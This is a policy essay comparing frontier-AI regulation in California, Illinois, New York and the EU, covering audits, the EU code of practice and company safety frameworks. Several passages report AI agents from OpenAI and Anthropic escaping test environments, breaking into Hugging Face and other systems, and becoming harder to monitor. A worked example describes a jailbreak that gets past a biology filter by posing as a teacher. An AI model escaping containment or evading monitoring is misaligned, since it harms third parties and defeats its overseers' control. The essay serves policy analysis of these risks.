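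Illinois already collects money from large developers, in proportionate shares, to administer the act. The state could pay auditors from a similar fund and assign them itself, though legislators would have to change the rule that the developer retains the auditor. Having a second team repeat part of each audit would be cheaper. The right to restrict auditors' note-taking would make this harder, because the second team might have no record of what the first one saw.

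The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee, the checking and the bonus for accuracy at the same time, so the experiment's main comparison cannot show which change mattered most. Random assignment also needs a supply of competent, independent auditors, and few people outside the developers know how to test frontier models. Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". If only two firms were qualified, choosing between them at random would do little to make either more independent.

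Gujarat's auditors also measured emissions with instruments against a limit set by the state, so a second team could sample the same chimney and show that the first reading was wrong. A second team could likewise check whether a developer ran its novice test before a release, so the lesson applies well to the compliance check that Illinois requires. It applies much less to judging whether a plan is adequate, because nobody can pay auditors a bonus for the right answer when experts disagree about whether a 10-point limit is safe or reckless.

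The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear what a regulator would do if their readings were reported honestly. In Illinois, an honest audit report exposes the developer to a first penalty of at most $1 million and to the reactions of customers and investors who read the published version. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, which compares the three states' laws, favours starting with transparency because fixed rules would go out of date. Compliance audits fit that argument because they hold a company to its own current plan and don't write any particular test into law. But like SB 53, they give the company a reason to promise less, and a good auditor makes that reason stronger.

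## The European Union's duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the models' risks but lets them choose how. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this by demanding documents from developers, testing their models and ordering changes, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules. The Commission can also take a dangerous model off the market, which no official can do under the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

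### Which models the duties cover

Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts.

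The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue test. If the chatbot developer in the earlier examples used 2 × 10^25 calculations to train its model, SB 53 would not apply to the model, but Article 55 would, even if the company were a start-up with no customers. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it is less capable than its training calculations suggest, and the Commission decides. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

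The Act also covers a broader range of risks than California's law. It defines a systemic risk as one that arises from a model's advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Large-scale voter manipulation by a model could fall under this definition but not under California's, which covers only mass casualties and very large property damage.

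### What Article 55 requires

A developer of such a model must:

  * evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing;

  * assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;

  * track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures;

  * give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

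Article 55 does not name a test or set a limit on acceptable risk. But it requires a developer to mitigate its risks, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to them and then follow that description. Words such as "adequate" and "state of the art" also give the Commission grounds to object to a weak plan, even if the developer followed it.

### The code of practice

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the four duties into ten commitments. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting it, and it came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but under *Article 55(2)* a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

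The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign when the code came out.

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, the EU's counterpart to California's frontier AI framework. In it, the company must explain how it will assess risks, when during development it will run tests, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as a model becomes more capable. The company sorts models into risk tiers that it defines itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what its models can do so far, so that the company plans for that tier before a model reaches it.

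The framework must also name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and assuring the company that these arrangements work.

### From a risk to a release

Suppose the chatbot developer signs the code. It keeps its novice test and its 10-point limit. All the results below are hypothetical.

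| Step | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Describes how a novice might use the chatbot to make a pathogen | Biological weapons go on the list of risks |
| Set the tiers | Writes in its framework that a gap above 10 points puts a model in the "high" tier, where it needs safeguards that bring the gap below 10 | The limit exists before the test |
| Analyse | Tests 50 novices in each group with the chatbot's filters off | Gap of 14, so the model is in the high tier |
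| Add safeguards | Installs a filter for dangerous biology questions and repeats the test | Gap of 4 |
| Bring in outsiders | Lets independent evaluators attack the filter. They find that posing as a teacher gets past it, and the developer repeats the test with novices who know the trick | Gap of 9 |
| Repair | Retrains the filter and tests again | Gap of 3 |
| Decide | Compares the result with the limit, allowing for error | Release |

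The developer could not release the model with a measured gap of 9 points, even though the limit is 10, because the code calls for a safety margin. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a test with 50 people in each group has a standard error of 3 points, so the measured gap could be 6 points too high or too low. To be 95% confident that the true gap is below 10, the developer needs a measured gap of about 5 or less. With 200 people in each group, 7.5 would be enough. The developer could therefore strengthen the filter or run a larger test.

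A company's analysis can miss a danger, so the code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can still describe these risks badly, for instance by considering biological weapons made by novices but not by trained biologists.

Before release, the developer writes a model report explaining why it judged the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it allowed, and what would make that judgement wrong, such as someone finding a new way past the model's filter. The report also includes the outside evaluators' findings. If users start sharing a new way past the filter after release, the developer must reconsider and update the report. Even if this doesn't happen, it must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

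### Beyond filing a plan

The rival with the 30-point limit could release a chatbot that scored 14 with no filter and still comply with the American state laws. But the Commission could demand the test results and the reasoning behind the limit under Article 91 and, if the answers were insufficient, evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the evaluation raised serious concerns, the Commission could require the rival to add safeguards. In an extreme case it could restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

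The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can test models without relying on the companies' own figures, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need them for the example above, because the 14-point gap a developer reports depends on whom it recruited and how hard those people tried.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with turnover of up to €500 million, and €1.2 billion for one with €40 billion. If postponing a release would cost €5 million, a company facing the €15 million maximum would have a financial reason to wait only if it saw at least a one-in-three chance of paying that fine. For the larger company, a one-in-240 chance of paying its maximum would be enough. No single penalty under SB 53 is large enough to give either company a financial reason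 to wait.

The power to remove a model may still matter more than fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a penalty.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the supervision before then as very cooperative. One set asked leading developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of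 their training data.

The developers answered the safety questions, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies in November. By then it had become more interested in the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

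On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Its scientific panel helped write the questions, which covered every case of a model breaching containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By late November the Commission had announced no findings or fines against either company.

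Under SB 53, OpenAI probably did not have to tell California about the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's code asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm.

The Commission did receive reports, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that they did not give her the full picture and that she had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A stricter deadline cannot fix that, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

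### Whether the Act applies during testing

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the agents escaped, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore has no authority over these incidents. If they are right, neither company had a legal duty to report them.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave a different reading. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this happened with Hugging Face.

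Both sides can find support in the wording. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duties began only at release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and an agent loose on the internet is arguably in such conditions, even if its developer never intended that. But a company might argue that it was running the kind of safety test the exemption is meant to encourage, though its case would be much weaker if the model was already on sale. The dispute also matters for planning, because if the exemption covers every test before release, a developer's most dangerous experiments may fall outside the duties.

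### The five questions

  1. Who writes the plan? The developer does. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a template framework that anyone may reuse, so companies could copy much of the text, as Braithwaite expected. The tiers and test results would still have to be their own.

  2. Who sees it? The AI Office gets the full framework within five business days of the company adopting it, and the model report by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases. The public has a weaker claim. Signatories publish summaries only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks in every case. For a company that sells in both places, European officials see the detail and Californians can read the public version.

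  3. Who judges it? The Commission can, at any time, but it does not have to approve anything before release, as HSE does with an oil platform's safety case. The code also asks for independent evaluators before release. A company can skip them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer picks the evaluators, which is the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

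  4. Does it bind? Article 55 binds every developer of a covered model. The code binds nobody by itself, so breaking a framework is not automatically an offence, as it is in California. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed in one of its duties under the Act, though it takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It can also pursue a company that kept to a bad plan, which California's Attorney General cannot easily do.

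  5. May the firm weaken it? It may, if it records the reason and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that setting criteria in advance means providers cannot flexibly adjust their tolerance before a release. I think this goes a little too far. The chatbot developer could still raise its limit from 10 points to 15 shortly before releasing a model that scored 14. But officials who can withdraw the model would hear of the change within days, and a framework must stay at least at the state of the art.

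### Too loose or too burdensome

The main complaint from people who want stronger rules is that the Commission depends on what developers tell it. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made this argument in an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. For example, a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 calculations when it had used 2 × 10^25 would escape the presumption of systemic risk. The letter also asks the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

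The Commission already has the legal powers to check. It has also opened an anonymous whistleblower channel that contractors may use, whereas SB 53's protections exclude them. But the Commission needs staff to use its powers, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports growing doubts about whether regulators have the resources. Virkkunen's remark about learning from the press suggests the critics are right for now, though the AI Office may be able to do more once its test environments are ready.

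Some critics also want tougher liability rules. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and Jahangir's podcast covers the calls to revive it. Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. That pressure would be especially useful to a regulator that can check only a few models a year.

Meta made the opposite complaint when it refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires. It had a point about outside evaluators, at least. Article 55 does not mention them, and the detailed requirement comes from the code, yet Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies to use outside experts. Formally, Meta may comply in some other way, but that freedom is worth less if the Commission judges adequacy by the code.

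Other companies objected to the cost and timing. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, since standards bodies had not yet finished a quality management standard for them. It began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. These duties may affect smaller developers more as computing gets cheaper and more models cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can raise that threshold, and a developer whose model resembles an existing safe one has less testing to do.

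A large developer should be able to afford the testing. If each novice in the example costs €500, a test with 100 people costs €50,000 and one with 400 costs €200,000, far less than the €5 million cost of a postponed release. Uncertainty may be a greater burden, because a developer in the EU could find out months after a launch that the Commission considers its limit too lax, while a British platform operator has the regulator's answer before it starts work. Approval in advance would remove that uncertainty, but it would also delay every release until the AI Office had read the report.

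## Whether required plans lead to fixed standards or take their place

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and the EU does the same unless the Commission objects. Some supporters see this as a step toward fixed standards. They expect companies to learn which tests and safeguards work, so that legislators can require the best ones. Critics fear that requiring plans will satisfy the demand for action and that stricter laws will never pass.

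### How plans could lead to rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place legal requirements on a scale. At one end are principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". At the other are specific rules, such as one that names the protocol a developer must use to test its models. Rules are easier to enforce and tell companies where they stand, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Schuett and his co-authors would start with principles, have regulators and outside bodies closely watch how developers apply them, and write more rules as good practice becomes clear. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

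  1. The risks change quickly and many safety practices are new, so a detailed rule written now might name the wrong measure.

  2. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and control access to the models.

  3. Developers' interests differ from the public's, so they need close supervision.

  4. Regulators know too little to write detailed rules, but they can more easily judge whether a company's own practice is good enough.

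  5. As practices settle and regulators gain expertise, they can turn more of the requirements into rules.

They also assume that the few companies concerned can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that it might be better to rely more on rules if any of these assumptions fails. American nuclear regulation largely went the other way, from concrete rules towards principles.

SB 53 follows only part of this advice. Schuett and his co-authors would require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and would let regulators correct a company that fell short. They suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new system, and that some officials might work permanently in the companies' offices. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is closer to these proposals than SB 53 is, so if California failed to develop good rules, that would not disprove their argument.

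Holden Karnofsky proposed a more specific route in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if they are not. In his example, the commitment would apply once a model could give a college-educated amateur with about $50,000 and six months, say, a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it.

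Karnofsky expected companies to test these commitments voluntarily for a year or two. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulators could then write rules based on what had proved practical, perhaps as early as late 2026. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that releasing early versions of the commitments and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

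Legislation came sooner than he expected. California enacted SB 53 a year after he wrote about if-then commitments, but neither that law nor the later state laws specify a capability that must trigger a safeguard.

### How plans could take the place of rules

The opposing case combines several complaints, including Krawiec's criticism of cosmetic compliance and the objections of Americans for Responsible Innovation to SB 53. Its first argument is that legislators act on AI when the public is worried, and a planning law lets them show they have acted without forcing any company to do something expensive.

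Companies then write vague plans, because vague promises are hard to break, and they weaken any promise that becomes costly. If they measure themselves against their rivals, one company that weakens its plan gives the others a reason to do the same. Opponents of a stricter law can argue that companies already have plans. They can also ask Congress to bar states from requiring anything beyond risk plans.

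Evidence that companies weaken their plans doesn't settle the argument, because Karnofsky also expected them to. He warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulators would eventually have to be stricter than the companies would be with themselves. The two sides disagree about whether companies' promises will become precise and similar enough for legislators to copy, and whether legislators will keep adding to planning laws.

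### What companies have promised so far

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most risk management in the industry is still voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies that made the promise had not published a framework.

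The researchers, from SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention, and up to 100% on one it covered in exemplary detail. A framework earned less for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will". The last column of the table shows what a company would have scored if it had copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion.

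| Subject | Median company | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance, such as audit and board oversight | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The companies broadly agree on which dangers to watch. Nine of the twelve track two to four areas of risk, usually from among weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Ten scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

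They agree much less on numbers. Eight scored 10% or less for giving measurable thresholds, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" often replaced figures. No company stated what probability of a given amount of harm it would consider unacceptable. Common practice therefore offers legislators almost nothing they could copy into a limit on biological risk.

On governance, by contrast, the companies' best provisions combined would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Companies in banking, aviation and nuclear power have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees. Yet among the twelve AI companies, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies have failed to adopt mature governance practices, while mature practices for risk analysis may not exist yet.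 If so, the argument for waiting until companies have learned more applies to capability limits but hardly at all to governance, and a state could require an internal auditor now.

The scores are limited because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark and judged only what the frameworks contain, not what the companies do. They also checked whether a company had a threshold, not whether it was a good one, so the chatbot developer with a 10-point limit and its rival with a 30-point limit could have scored the same. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Other scorers rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta came slightly ahead here. At least some of the frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect, so the scores cannot show whether legal force has made companies more precise.

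### Companies that lowered their own bar

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. By August it had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. An earlier draft had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out.

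Under Google DeepMind's earlier framework, a model would reach one danger level if it could, for example, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The later version refers instead to a "substantial" acceleration from "historical rates". It also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors have already put on the market.

Comparing a model with competitors' models can lower standards even if each company takes only small steps. Suppose two chatbot developers each allow themselves to score 2 points worse on the novice test than the other's latest model. If the first releases a model with a 10-point gap, the gap could reach 20 points after five more releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues, however, that a company with a fixed limit could lose out to competitors with weaker safeguards. Both points are good reasons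 for a common limit that companies don't set themselves.

SB 53 would now require a large developer to publish a justification for changes like these if they were material. Publishing it would help outsiders tell whether the company made the change because it had learned something or because a promise was inconvenient, but a poor justification would not stop the change.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

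Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the first plans of this kind. The May 2025 version committed the company to pause training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company rebuilt the policy around documents it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

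The old promise already allowed an exception. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses of this sort so that careful companies would not simply lose the race to careless ones. But the old exception applied only after a rival had done something reckless, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic carry on whenever the race is close, as it usually is at the frontier.

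Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change. Stelling and colleagues connect the change with the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, if a gap above 10 points means shelving a model that cost a billion dollars, the staff who design the novice test have a strong reason to design one that gives a gap of 9. Refinery teams may feel similar pressure when managers cannot easily reject their recommendations. The argument is sound, but a company could also address the problem by having outsiders run the test.

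The point about competitors is stronger. If one company pauses and four others carry on, the public gains little. That is a good reason not to rely on one company's promise, and an equally good reason to pass a law that binds all five. Supporters of the step-by-step view can therefore treat the episode as a failed first attempt that showed what the law needs to do. Critics can respond that the most demanding promise disappeared before any legislature had copied it.

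SB 53 would let the company make such a change if it published the new version of its framework with a justification. Ignoring the pledge while it was still in the framework would break the law.

The law may not have covered the pledge. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose name and timing suggest that the company wrote it to meet the law. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If the Frontier Compliance Framework is the document that binds Anthropic in California, the state could not have enforced the company's boldest promise under the duty to follow a framework, because that promise was in a different document. Other developers could also keep two documents, a cautious one for the Attorney General and an ambitious one for the public, though the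 ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

### OpenAI asks California for stricter duties

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, which it had opposed the year before. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as well as after release. It also wanted stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

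OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. An agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring without attacking anyone else would not count, though the separate security duty might cover it. The proposal would also set few requirements for how good the monitoring must be. OpenAI had some monitoring when its agents escaped, so a duty simply to monitor might not have prevented the attack.

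*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports criticism from Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who said the change would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made a similar argument to Newsom in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

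The charge is only partly convincing. SB 53 requires a framework only from developers with revenue above $500 million, so an amendment limited to the same companies would not affect most start-ups. Kimura's worry applies only if legislators later extend the duty. But the burden would be uneven among the companies already covered. If monitoring cost $50 million a year, it would use about 10% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold and 0.1% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Kimura's company specialises in AI control systems and might gain customers from a wider duty, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

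OpenAI's mixed motives may help explain how a company's practice becomes law, and they do not make its request bad policy. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already accepted the expense and delay of a safeguard gains if its competitors must accept them too. The argument that plans lead to rules depends on companies asking for such laws, and OpenAI did so less than a year after SB 53 took effect. But the request came only after a public failure, and it asked for measures OpenAI was adopting anyway. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because of competition, so it would have a similar reason to want a law that made everyone pause.

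In November, Newsom's expert panel proposed replacing SB 53's original reporting rules, but the legislature had not done so by late that month.

### The federal order and the White House accord

On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought a uniform national policy on AI and discouraged states from regulating it. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast.

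A president has limited power to displace state laws alone. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, this displacement, called pre-emption, generally requires an act of Congress. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. New York then amended its law, Illinois added yearly audits, and California passed two laws on auditors. Colorado narrowed its AI law in May 2026, but that law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and the state may have had reasons unrelated to the order.

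The order is poor evidence that plans block stricter laws, because it also threatened the planning laws. An act of Congress modelled on SB 53 would be a better test. If Congress made SB 53's duties a national minimum, Illinois could keep its audits and New York its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. If Congress made them a maximum, the states would lose both rules, and a law that began as a first step would have become the limit. Wiener's suggestion that SB 53 would make a good national standard could lead to either result.

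The White House accord of 29 September 2026 fits the critics' account more closely. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The federal government responded to a summer in which agents had broken into other organisations' systems by letting the companies police themselves.

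The accord addresses a weakness in governance, which includes audit and board oversight. Google DeepMind scored 12% in this area, Meta 15%, xAI 16% and Nvidia 23%. If a company covered by SB 53 wrote the accord's promises into its framework, California could penalise it for breaking them. A company that left them out would face no such penalty, so each covered company's next framework will show how seriously it takes the accord.

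The accord has not ended the demand for rules either. In November, almost two months after the signing, Newsom's panel recommended that the state set baseline standards. So far, the record does not support the claim that planning laws satisfy legislators. There is support for a narrower worry, because states have added audits, shorter deadlines and an oversight office since SB 1047 failed, but none has set a limit on the risk a developer may accept.

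### When firmer rules have followed plans

The history of older industries suggests that experience with plans does not by itself lead to firmer rules. Massachusetts has required factories to write plans since 1989 but still does not make them carry those plans out. No disaster pushed the legislature to act, and it wanted to keep local businesses competitive. California, by contrast, tightened its refinery rules in 2017, five years after the Richmond fire. Independent investigators had traced the fire to a particular kind of steel and to advice that managers had rejected, so the state knew which parts of the planning process to change.

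Fixed standards are also easier to add to required plans when the result can be measured. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) could add *Salmonella* limits for poultry parts to its long-standing requirement that plants write safety plans because laboratories could count how many samples tested positive. The juice rule required both a plan and a fixed reduction in microbes from the start, and pasteurisation was a known way to achieve that reduction.

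China may be the nearest example in AI of general requirements leading to fixed standards. Its 2023 measures on generative AI required providers to pass a security assessment before release, with broad aims such as avoiding discrimination. In April 2025, a national standard added technical specifications and numerical thresholds for 31 categories of risk, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The standard is only a recommendation, and it mainly concerns problems such as harmful content. Testers can measure such problems by asking a chatbot a thousand questions and counting the bad answers, but they cannot use this method to measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

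A regulator also needs legal powers that can withstand lawsuits and changes of administration. USDA lost its power to close a plant for failing *Salmonella* tests after Supreme Beef sued. In 2017, EPA required some chemical plants to consider safer technology. A new administration repealed that requirement in 2019, EPA restored it in 2024, and it is under threat again. Firmer rules that lasted usually added to the plan instead of replacing it. California's refineries still analyse their own hazards, but they can no longer reject a safer design on cost alone.

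AI now meets some of these conditions. The Hugging Face attack was a clear public failure, and Newsom's panel has proposed changes. Legislators could write fixed rules on monitoring, the isolation of test environments, internal audit and reporting deadlines, because an outsider can check whether a company has complied. A limit on how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen is much further off, because experts disagree on what the novice test measures. New York's oversight office will be able to make rules from January 2027, while California's legislature will have to pass a new law for almost every change.
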